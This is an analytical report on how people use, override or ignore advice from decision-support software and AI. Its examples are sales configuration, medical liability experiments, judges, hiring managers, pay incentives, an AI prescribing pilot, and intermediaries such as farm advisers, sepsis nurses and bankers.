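Lynne Markus and Mark Keil present a case study of an expert system for sales representatives in their 1994 MIT Sloan Management Review article, *If We Build It, They Will Come*. They write that companies usually blame disuse on unfriendly software or on line managers who fail to promote it. They think a third cause, "bad business system design", is often the real one. A company can improve one part of a process and make the whole process worse, as when engineers design an excellent product that the factory cannot easily make. They argue that in extreme cases, managers cannot get people to use the resulting system, however hard they try.

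CONFIG fits this argument well. The engineers made configurations more accurate but quotations slower, and representatives needed quotations to make sales. The 1985 link dealt with one of the representatives' original complaints but left them with slower quotations. Even their complaint that CONFIG was hard to use may have been partly about the job it gave them. Keil (1995), in *Usefulness and Ease of Use*, concluded from a field study that how easy people find a system may depend on how well it fits their task.

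Markus and Keil advise treating system building as the redesign of a business process. For example, CompuSys could have had a specialist run CONFIG once a customer was ready to order, which would have spared representatives the extra time and limited the work to likely sales. It could also have charged sales offices for configuration errors, which would have raised *s*. Nobody tried either change, so the case does not show which would have worked. It also does not separate the effect of the missing incentive from that of the slow software, since representatives might have used a faster CONFIG without any reward.

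Jones and Smith had based CONFIG on Verifier, their successful earlier project. One manager later described their attitude as "we can hit that home run again". Verifier's success was good evidence that the team could build a working expert system, but it gave no indication that sales representatives would give up their time to solve a problem that mattered more to another division.

### Who takes the blame

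Doctors face a different problem, because they can be sued for a bad decision. A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. A careless decision that causes no injury is normally not grounds for a malpractice case.

| | Patient does well | Patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | No lawsuit. The software may get some of the credit. | The doctor can cite the advice as a defence, but the patient's lawyer may say that the doctor trusted a machine blindly. |
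| Doctor rejected the advice | No lawsuit. Few people notice that the override was right. | The record may show that the doctor dismissed a correct warning. |

A doctor therefore gains little by overriding bad advice and saving a patient from harm, but may lose a great deal by overriding good advice. How courts and juries react determines which of the two boxes on the right is worse for the doctor.

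Legal scholars first expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual advice, because courts tend to protect doctors who give standard care. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, point out that doctors will be slower to adopt AI and will tend to reject its surprising recommendations, including correct ones, if departing from standard practice exposes them to liability whatever the AI recommends.

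### Experiments with mock jurors

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in March 2020 on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to suggest chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

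Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American cases may go to a jury.

| AI recommended, and the doctor... | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
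|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects a standard recommendation both disagrees with the AI and gives unusual care, so the second row combines two possible faults. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment separates the two. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the other dose. Doctors who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.09 if they agreed with the AI and 3.87 if they didn't. Agreeing with the AI therefore raised the score by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68.

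These results contradict the prediction that juries would punish doctors for accepting unusual advice. But the effect was about two thirds smaller in the later American sample, where agreeing with the AI added 0.42 points and giving standard care added 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly treat this as a successful replication because the pattern was the same, though the smaller effect also matters to a doctor deciding how much to fear a jury. Both experiments used a single written case, with no lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion among jurors.

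Neither experiment included a doctor working without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one that did, with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

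A radiologist who heeds enough of an AI's correct flags would lose fewer lawsuits than one working alone. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 100 bleeds, each leads to a lawsuit, and juries behave like these participants. The radiologist loses 56 cases. Now add an AI that flags 60 of the 100. Juries side with 20 of the 40 patients whose bleeds both missed. If the radiologist dismisses all 60 correct flags, the patients win another 45 cases, for a total of 65. But each flag the radiologist heeds prevents a lawsuit, so the AI leaves them worse off only if they dismiss more than 80 percent of its correct flags.

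*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used software to detect bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression, and about a third thought the time they spent on its false alerts outweighed its benefits. A radiologist who dismisses an alert may therefore be doing what most colleagues would do, and still look negligent to a jury that never sees the false alerts.

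Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can correct some of this. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI flag. Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

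Deciding before seeing the advice has the drawbacks described earlier, but it also offers legal protection, which might persuade a hospital to adopt the practice whether or not it improves diagnosis. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses something.

### Defensive compliance and defensive rejection

Doctors who fear blame can follow the software's recommendation even when they think it is wrong, which is *defensive compliance*. Suppose an AI flags a scan that looks normal to the radiologist. The radiologist loses little by ordering another scan, since the patient has the worry and somebody else pays. If the radiologist bears a tenth of the burden of the extra scan but half of the loss from a missed bleed, the probability of a bleed at which they order the scan will be a fifth of what it should be. Grayson Baird,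 who worked on the experiments at Brown, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because wrongly contradicting it will count against them.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) looked for this behaviour directly in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI the first time. Later they saw results presented as an AI program's, which the researchers had made wrong in 12 cases. The researchers told them before one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and before another that they would not. The table shows how often the radiologists made the same mistake as the AI in those 12 cases.

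| Type of mistake | No AI (%) | AI result not kept (%) | AI result kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-up (8 healthy patients) | 51.4 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| No follow-up (4 patients with cancer) | 2.7 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

Keeping a record raised unnecessary follow-ups by a statistically significant 5.5 percentage points. Missed cancers also increased, but that could have been due to chance. This is the most direct evidence of defensive compliance, but it is limited. The analysis covered five radiologists and 40 readings of healthy patients, so 5.5 points amounts to about two readings. The AI's wrong results raised unnecessary follow-ups by 29 points even when the radiologists thought nobody would keep those results, which suggests that most of the effect came from ordinary persuasion. The record might matter more with a real patient and a real risk of a lawsuit. According to *Radiologist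 burnout*, some hospitals keep permanent records of what the AI found.

*Defensive rejection* means avoiding or ignoring the software for fear of being blamed for its mistakes. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews about psychiatry in which one psychiatrist said that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others worried about what would happen if they departed from the AI's recommendation and turned out to be wrong.

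The evidence that fear leads doctors to reject AI is weaker than the evidence that it leads them to comply. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* surveyed 109 staff at one Romanian centre in 2026 and found that people with a more defensive attitude were less likely to say they intended to adopt AI. The correlation was −0.31, which would account for about a tenth of the variation, and the survey measured intentions rather than decisions about patients. Some respondents may have disliked AI but had little fear of the law.

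Fear of liability can lead doctors to follow software's advice or to avoid it, probably depending on whether they can choose not to see it. When a hospital installs software that puts its findings on file, a doctor cannot avoid the advice, and agreeing with it is safer. When the software is optional, a worried doctor can leave it closed so that there is no recommendation on record to contradict. Making disagreement less risky might therefore reduce overreliance among doctors who see the advice and persuade more doctors to look at it. A hospital could do this by recording a doctor's reasons for an override along with the software's error rate, though nobody seems to have tested whether that changes what doctors do.

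### What colleagues think

Using AI can hurt a doctor's reputation even if no one sues. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for a doctor who did not use generative AI, 4.99 for one who used it to check their own decision, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for deciding.

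The German doctors in the liability experiment were also judging fellow doctors, and they judged a doctor who accepted AI advice more favorably than one who rejected it. This is compatible with the finding by Yang and colleagues, who asked how skilled the doctor seemed, since a doctor who relies on a tool gives others less evidence of skill. Tacconelli and colleagues instead asked whether a decision was defensible when the hospital already used the tool routinely. A doctor may therefore want the software's support on record but prefer that colleagues not see them asking for it.

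That would favour private use, which a hospital cannot monitor. If the hospital made consultation routine for certain cases, using the tool would no longer suggest that a doctor needed help. Concern for reputation can also push doctors towards recommended care, as in a trial that ranked clinicians against their peers on antibiotic prescribing.

### Different goals and mistakes

Judges and managers often see a score that they are free to override. Their overrides can look like errors when they are pursuing a goal that the score leaves out.

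Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when judges in Virginia began to see scores for a convicted person's risk of reoffending. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending.

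Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. This leniency would be underuse if the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent crime, but a judge who also considers blame can believe the score completely and still give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than a 45-year-old with a lower score. More accurate predictions or an explanation of how the software works would not change that judge's mind.

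Bail judges have a narrower task, largely predicting whether a defendant will cause trouble before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. Different goals are a less convincing explanation for these overrides, because the researchers judged them by the outcome that bail decisions are meant to prevent.

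Judges' incentives may still play some part. The public may hear about it if a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody can know whether a person who was detained would have caused trouble. A judge who wanted to avoid criticism would therefore detain too many people, for much the same reason that a radiologist orders too many follow-up scans.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants, but managers could hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Workers stayed about 15 percent longer after the companies introduced the test. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions to the test's ratings hired workers who left sooner.

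Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many managers were biased or mistaken, and that better knowledge of the applicants cannot explain all the exceptions. Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good worker, and a manager might prefer someone who works quickly but leaves after six months. A manager might also prefer someone pleasant to work with, which would be the manager's goal rather than the company's. In that case the company would have grounds to limit exceptions even though the manager had made no mistake.

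Showing people the results of their own overrides is one way to tell whether they are making mistakes or pursuing a different goal from the software's. A manager who wants workers to stay has a reason to override less often after learning that the workers hired that way left early. A judge who is lenient with young people on principle already expects more of them to reoffend, so seeing those results gives the judge no reason to change. If the judge's leniency needs a remedy, it is for lawmakers to decide what sentencing should achieve.

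### Paying people to use AI carefully

A person can also overuse advice because their pay makes careful thought a poor bargain. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this with a simple model, in work they first released in November 2025. Suppose that a right answer earns *R*, a wrong one costs *L*, and solving the problem alone takes effort worth *E*. A person who cares only about their own reward will accept the AI's answer when

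AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − *E*/(*R* + *L*).

If a right answer earns 10 pence, a wrong one costs 10 pence and avoiding the effort is worth 2 pence, the last term is 2/20, or 10 percentage points. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time alone will then accept answers from an AI that is right only 70 percent of the time. A bonus for solving the problem correctly without the AI can remove this bias. The bonus should equal the value of avoiding the effort divided by the person's own chance of being right, so here it is 2/0.8 = 2.5 pence.

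Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the picture themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 3 more if they had solved the picture themselves. The third earned the same 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The last row of the table multiplies accuracy by the number of pictures completed.

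| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly (%) | 50.5 | 13.0 | 19.9 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer (%) | 17.3 | 45.4 | 31.8 |
| Accuracy (%) | 64.3 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers, approximately | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer directly. But many participants collected the bonus by choosing to solve the picture themselves and then entering the AI's answer, as several admitted. A manager who looked only at the first row would greatly overestimate how independent people had become.

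Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. But the improvement was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they gave fewer right answers in the five minutes than people with no bonus. Slower but more accurate work might be worthwhile for a radiologist reading brain scans but not for a clerk sorting mail.

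The targeted bonus also discouraged people from accepting the AI's answer when accepting was the right choice. On pictures where people tended to do better than the AI, it reduced direct acceptance from 22 to 13 percent, as intended. On pictures where the AI did better, it reduced acceptance by more, from 73 to 52 percent. The experiment shows convincingly that pay changes how people use AI. It is much weaker evidence that an employer could use pay to produce calibrated reliance, particularly in jobs where nobody learns the right answer for months.

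### Loosening checks as a record builds up

An alternative is to decide in advance how much checking the software needs and reduce it as evidence accumulates. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 does this. An AI from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments from a short list to patients who have not seen a doctor. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI is advisory software, in this report's sense, only in the first stage, because after that it makes the decision itself.

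The number of prescriptions checked at each stage limits how low an error rate it can establish. If a physician checks 100 prescriptions and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 without a serious error, the limit is 0.6 percent. Those limits may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would do little harm and a doctor could correct them later. For a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand if the AI chose it wrongly, 500 prescriptions would be far too few.

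The weekly sample has to detect any later decline, for example if the company changes its model or a different kind of patient starts to use the service. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 2 percent. The chance of seeing at least one error in a given week is 33 percent, and it would take about eight weeks for that chance to reach 95 percent.

These figures hold only if the physician notices every error. A physician who has approved 90 prescriptions in a row without finding a mistake has little reason to read the next one closely, and an employer that pays per review gives them a reason to hurry. The company or the state could test reviewers by adding a few prescriptions with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught only half, a record of 100 approvals with no errors found would be consistent with a true error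 rate of about 6 percent.

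## People who stand between the software and the decision-maker

In the Utah pilot, a physician approves the first hundred acne prescriptions, so the AI's advice reaches those patients only through an intermediary who can stop it. Agronomists play a similar role for farmers, and nurses sometimes do for doctors. Intermediaries can bring advice to people who would never open the software, but they can also make people accept bad advice, so it matters exactly what they do.

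### What an intermediary can do

An intermediary can enter the data for the decision-maker. An agronomist who types in soil results for 60 farms spares 60 farmers from learning the program. This mostly increases how often the software is consulted. It improves the advice only if the agronomist's figures are better than the ones the farmers would have entered.

Filtering out false alarms improves the advice the decision-maker sees. Suppose software flags 100 patients and 13 of the alerts are true, about the rate for Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. A nurse spends five minutes on each alert and dismisses 70 of the 87 false ones and one of the true ones. The doctor then gets 29 calls, 12 of them (41 percent) about real cases. If responding is worthwhile only when the chance of a real case is above 20 percent, the doctor should ignore the raw alerts but answer the nurse's calls. The filtering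 takes just over eight hours of nursing time.

*Translating* advice to local conditions helps when the intermediary knows something the software doesn't, such as that one corner of a field floods every spring. *Carrying complaints back* to the developers can improve the software even for people who never meet the intermediary, but only if someone acts on the complaints. CONFIG's engineers left the sales representatives' complaints unresolved for about two years, and the representatives went on ignoring the system.

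*Vouching* for the software is different, because it can make people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. It improves their judgement only if the intermediary vouches selectively, which requires knowing where the software fails. Intermediaries can learn this faster because they see more cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, it took about 38 cases to see ten disagreements between the person and the software. A doctor who sees one flagged patient a week would need nine months to see that many cases, while a nurse who handles 20 a day would need two days. But the nurse learns where the software fails only by finding out what happened to the patients.

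### FARMSCAPE

After farmers had left most decision support packages unused, a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, started a project called FARMSCAPE in the north-east of the country. The team wanted to learn whether farmers would value a crop simulator if scientists ran it for them to simulate their own fields. The simulator, APSIM, estimates how a crop will grow given the weather, the soil and the farmer's decisions. McCown, Carberry and colleagues (2002) describe the project's first ten years.

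The scientists first measured how much water the soil could hold, by ponding water on a small area, and how much it held at the time, by taking cores. Farmers and commercial consultants doubted that the simulator would work, so the team compared its results with trials on local farms and with the farmers' own past crops.

Besides winning acceptance, this comparison gave farmers a way to test the simulator. A farmer who waits to see whether a program is right gets one result per season, but past crops supply several at once, with outcomes the farmer already knows. If the simulator had been badly wrong about those seasons, the farmer would have had good reason to reject it.

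Farmers and their advisers then met the scientists for "what if" sessions. A farmer might ask what would happen if he planted now instead of waiting for rain. The scientist ran the simulator with the farm's soil and decades of local weather records, which gave a range of likely yields instead of one forecast. The group discussed whether the result was believable and what it meant for the farm, and usually came up with another question. McCown, Hochman and Carberry explain in *In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management* that the scientists were trying to give farmers something like experience, including experience of choices too risky or slow to try on real land, rather than tell them what to do.

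Some farmers took up the scientists' methods. They built or borrowed rigs to take soil cores, and bought ovens and balances to measure the water in them. When the project ended and they lost access to the simulator, some worked out their own shortcuts. One farmer, interviewed ten years later, described neighbours who were fertilising and ploughing when only the top 30 centimetres of soil was moist. He would not plant sorghum until the moisture reached a depth of at least 60 to 70 centimetres.

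That farmer had stopped using the software but still applied what he had learned from it. McCown (2002) reviewed nine efforts to develop decision support for farms and found that farmers had often learned from a system and could then drop it without loss. A count of current users would include these farmers as cases of disuse, although the software had already helped them.

The evidence that FARMSCAPE changed farming is good but has limits. The team used polls before and after meetings, questionnaires, and repeated interviews by an independent interviewer, but had no comparison group of similar farmers. The timing also helped FARMSCAPE. Cotton grown without irrigation was new to the area and the seasons were unusually dry, so farmers had more reason than usual to want advice. When McCown and colleagues asked one farmer why so few others used decision support systems, he said the systems were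 like doctors, whom nobody visits while "travelling well enough".

Farm software may also go unused because each farmer needs it so rarely. A program that deals with one kind of decision may be useful for a few weeks every few years, and the farmer forgets how it works in between. An adviser with many clients needs the same program far more often. McCown's review found that several projects had returned to having an expert run the simulator for the farmer, as specialists did before decision support systems existed.

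### Yield Prophet

The drawback of FARMSCAPE was the time it took. *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers* (Hochman, van Rees and colleagues, 2009) credits the project's effects largely to the scientists' intensive work with their clients, and calls that work "economically unsustainable". The project team first tried training and accrediting commercial agronomists to run the sessions. It then worked with the Birchip Cropping Group in Victoria to develop Yield Prophet, an internet service built on the same simulator.

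Yield Prophet users describe their own field, and the service estimates the crop's likely yield and the effects of different choices. Users can check again during the season, for example to decide whether recent rain justifies more fertiliser. Hochman and colleagues argue that this suits how managers decide, which is to look for a good enough choice, then watch what happens and adjust. Many earlier packages instead calculated a single best plan.

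Yield Prophet still relies on data about the particular field, and an adviser can still go through the results with the farmer. But a scientist no longer has to be present, so the farmer may have no one to ask why a result looks strange. The number of subscribers would not show how much this matters, because one consultant's subscription could inform decisions on dozens of farms, and a farmer might subscribe and never change a decision. The best test would compare the decisions and yields of farmers who got the service alone with those of farmers who also had an adviser to discuss it with.

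### Farm advisers in Britain and Sweden

Advisers seem much readier than farmers to use decision support. Rose, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Decision support tools for agriculture*, surveyed 244 farmers in England and Wales, then interviewed 45 farmers and 33 advisers. They defined a tool broadly, to include apps and printed guides. By that definition, 49 percent of the farmers used at least one tool to make decisions, and 28 percent named software among the tools they found most useful. All 33 advisers used tools regularly. Some said their clients did not see using such tools as a farmer's job.

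A farmer who never opens a program may therefore still act on its advice, much like the managers Little describes, who used models without realising it. But this probably doesn't explain most disuse. *Advisors as key partners for achieving adoption at scale* (Jakku, Fleming and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that among farmers who said they would not use certain climate tools, only 10 percent said this was because they relied on advisers for those decisions.

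Rose and colleagues identified 15 factors that influenced whether people used a tool, including its performance, ease of use, cost, fit with the particular farm, and recommendations from peers. Farmers often heard about tools from their agronomist, and some changed their record-keeping software when the agronomist did. Farmers' choices also influenced advisers, who had to be able to read their clients' data. Yet when manufacturers presented their products at a workshop, they seldom mentioned advisers or other farmers as a way to reach users.

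Advisers widely used one program for planning fertiliser even though they disliked it. They described it as "a beast", and one said he sometimes wanted to throw it out of the window. They kept using it because it produced the records that inspectors wanted. Use alone is a poor measure of success, because a program can help a farmer pass an inspection without improving any decisions about fertiliser.

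Rose and colleagues think help with compliance and marketing is particularly influential, but they say their data can't rank the factors numerically. Their interviews are better evidence of what people consider than of what would change if a designer improved one feature.

Swedish research looked more closely at what advisers do with a tool once they have it. CropSAT, a free website funded by the Swedish Board of Agriculture, uses satellite images to show where a crop is growing thickly or thinly within a field. The user decides how much nitrogen to apply at each of five levels of growth, and the website produces a file that the farmer can load into a fertiliser spreader.

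Choosing those five amounts is the hard part. A thin patch might need more nitrogen, or it might be short of water, in which case extra fertiliser would be wasted. The image can't show which, but a person who walks the field may be able to tell. Lundström and Lindblom (2018), in *Motivations and Needs for Adoption of the Agricultural Decision Support System CropSAT*, interviewed 14 crop advisers and found four approaches. Some advisers did not use CropSAT, some used it only if they had to, some used it themselves and told the farmer how to fertilise, and some worked through it with the farmer. The same adviser might take different approaches with different clients.

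Working together helps because the farmer knows the field's history and the adviser knows more about crops in general. It also teaches the farmer to use the tool. But Lundström and Lindblom suggest that advisers who see themselves as experts with reliable answers may find CropSAT uncomfortable, because it adds to what they could get wrong. The advisers asked for more support in using it. The study did not measure yields or wasted fertiliser, so it can't show which approach leads to better decisions.

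### Sepsis Watch at Duke

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour. A separate program checks every five minutes whether patients already meet written criteria for the condition. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier warning system at Duke had caused alert fatigue without improving patients' outcomes. The team that built Sepsis Watch therefore did not want to send more alerts to the doctors and nurses treating the patients. It sent them instead to the rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital.

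The nurse on duty reviewed the emergency department's patients on a tablet and sorted them into lists. She telephoned an emergency doctor about every patient who had sepsis or was at high risk. If the doctor agreed that a patient needed treatment, the nurse tracked whether staff completed each step on time. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 were at high risk.

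The nurses called about all of these patients, so they did little filtering of the most serious alerts. The team had already done much of that by choosing a threshold that would produce no more than four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. The nurse's contribution was to follow up, since a doctor can dismiss a pop-up with one click but has to answer a colleague on the telephone.

The nurses also reported problems to the developers. At first they called the nurse in charge of admissions, who was supposed to pass the message on. When this did not work well enough, they began calling the patient's own nurse directly. They had also been keeping notes on a standard paper form beside the tablet, so the developers added longer comments and a flag for treatments that doctors had ordered but nobody had yet given.

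Much of the nurses' work left no trace in the system. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) calls it "repair work", because Sepsis Watch disrupted relationships that people then had to mend. Rapid response nurses, who had previously had little contact with emergency doctors, were now ringing them to suggest that a patient might have sepsis. They had to manage the usual hierarchy between doctors and nurses and think about how to present a risk score. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. A call log would not show, for example, that a nurse had waited until the doctor was free to listen.

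*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that doctors sometimes responded to the nurses' calls with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the system had picked out a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro did not have a good answer, "because it's based on an algorithm." Duke's clinical leaders had chosen a more accurate model over one that was easier to interpret. That may have been the right choice, but the nurses had to defend it to the doctors.

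Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project also took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. If 21 patients a day needed a call from the nurse, that is roughly an hour of preparation for each patient called in the first year.

The benefit to patients is much less clear, because Sendak and colleagues give no results for patients' health. Their main planned measure was how often staff completed the recommended treatment steps. Before the launch, 51 percent of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. Raising that figure might not save lives. CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths* reports on a review that found no evidence of lower mortality when hospitals followed the national sepsis protocol, which includes these steps.

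Duke planned to compare patients before and after the launch. That comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the nurses. The nurses might have improved care without machine learning, by telephoning doctors about every patient who met the written criteria. Those patients made up about two thirds of the daily total.

### A banker's name on the advice

A field experiment at a large German savings bank isolates the effect of vouching better than any of these cases. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained an AI model to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans. In September 2021, 27 bankers judged ten loans each, saw the AI's estimate of the risk, and then gave their final recommendations. These recommendations matched the AI's 70 percent of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could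 easily be due to chance.

The researchers then approached customers in two branches and gave them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers decided once alone and again after seeing advice. Some saw the AI's advice, some saw advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and some saw the banker's advice with no mention of AI. The analysis covered 130 customers.

On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68 percent of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79 percent when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for customers' first decisions and other differences, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. The effect was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the safer ones, though the 9-point effect was not statistically significant. Customers who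 did not know that the banker had used AI followed the advice about as often as those who knew.

The customers read a description of who had produced the advice but did not discuss the loans with the banker, so the experiment tested only the effect of the description. A real banker could answer questions and might help customers recognise a poor recommendation, but a persuasive one might also make them more likely to agree with it.

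The label did not improve the advice, so whether customers gained depended on how good the advice already was. Seven of the ten recommendations were right. If the increase applied equally to right and wrong advice, then in every 100 decisions customers would follow about 11 more right recommendations and 5 more wrong ones, a net gain of 6. If only three in ten had been right, the same label would have produced a net loss of 6. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were 45 percent higher with the banker involved, but their model uses logarithms, which give great weight to investments that lose nearly everything, so the average gain in euros may have been much smaller.

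Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison online in 2024 with 87 people, who all saw the same advice and were told it was right about 70 percent of the time. Agreement was 71 percent with a banker and 65 percent without. After adjustment, the difference was 7 points, about half the difference found in the bank. Expectations of greater accuracy do not seem to explain why people followed the banker, because before seeing any advice they had guessed that bankers were right less than 70 percent of the time.

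The researchers conclude that the main reason was emotional trust, a feeling of comfort with the adviser. That is plausible for people who were unsure of their own decisions, for whom the evidence is strongest. But accounting for emotional trust reduced the overall effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Customers may also have felt awkward about rejecting a person's advice, or liked having somebody to share the blame.

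The same effect may not occur in farming or health care. A farmer may have known an agronomist for 20 years and can see how the neighbours' crops turned out, while a bank customer has little chance to check a stranger's loan advice. In the medical trials described earlier, care improved when the advice went to other staff as well as doctors. But those staff could do some of the work themselves, so the gain did not come from vouching alone.

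### Cost, commissions and borrowed authority

Intermediaries are expensive, and software may not make them cheaper. Nettle, Ingram and Ayre's *Digiwork* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 farm advisers and four technology company representatives in Britain and Australia. The advisers had to learn new tools, combine data from different systems and work out how to charge for the extra work. Neither country had an overall government programme to train them for it. Farms that can't afford a private adviser may therefore be left with the software alone, even if they need the most help using it.

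Some advisers also earn money from what they recommend. Suppose a program advises farmers to buy a product in 50 cases out of 100 and not to buy it in the other 50, and is right 80 percent of the time in both groups. A farmer who always follows the program makes 80 right decisions. Suppose an adviser on commission passes on the program's advice to buy, but also recommends buying in the other 50 cases. A farmer who always follows the adviser makes only 50 right decisions, 40 in the cases where the program said to buy and 10 in the rest. Half of the adviser's recommendations came from the program, so the farmer may not notice anything wrong.

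The good examples above mostly avoided this problem. The Swedish advisers did not work for companies that sold fertiliser or other supplies, and Yang and colleagues paid bankers for correct recommendations. A bank that paid its bankers for each loan sold might get a very different result from the same label. Some of the British advisers were alert to such interests. One said he would trust a manufacturer's tool about 50 percent, depending on the manufacturer and the research behind the tool.

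Honest intermediaries can still spread errors. If an agronomist with 60 clients misunderstands a setting in the program, all 60 may apply the wrong amount of fertiliser on the advice of someone they trust. People may also overestimate how thoroughly an intermediary has checked the advice. At the German bank, the bankers' involvement made customers more willing to follow the advice but did not make it more accurate. An organisation that puts a person's name on an AI's advice should therefore measure how many of the AI's errors that person catches.

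### Whether conversational AI makes intermediaries unnecessary

Language-model assistants can already do part of the job. Farmers can describe a problem in ordinary words instead of learning a program, ask "what if" as often as they like, and get an explanation at any hour. That could remove much of the cost that ended FARMSCAPE's sessions. It would also suit farmers who need advice on a particular problem only once every few years.

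But FARMSCAPE's answers came from a simulator that used measurements of the farmer's own soil, and farmers had seen it tested on their own past crops. An assistant that answers from general knowledge may be just as fluent about a field it has no data on. Connecting the assistant to a simulator and to local records would help a great deal, but someone would still have to take the soil cores or, in medicine, examine the patient.

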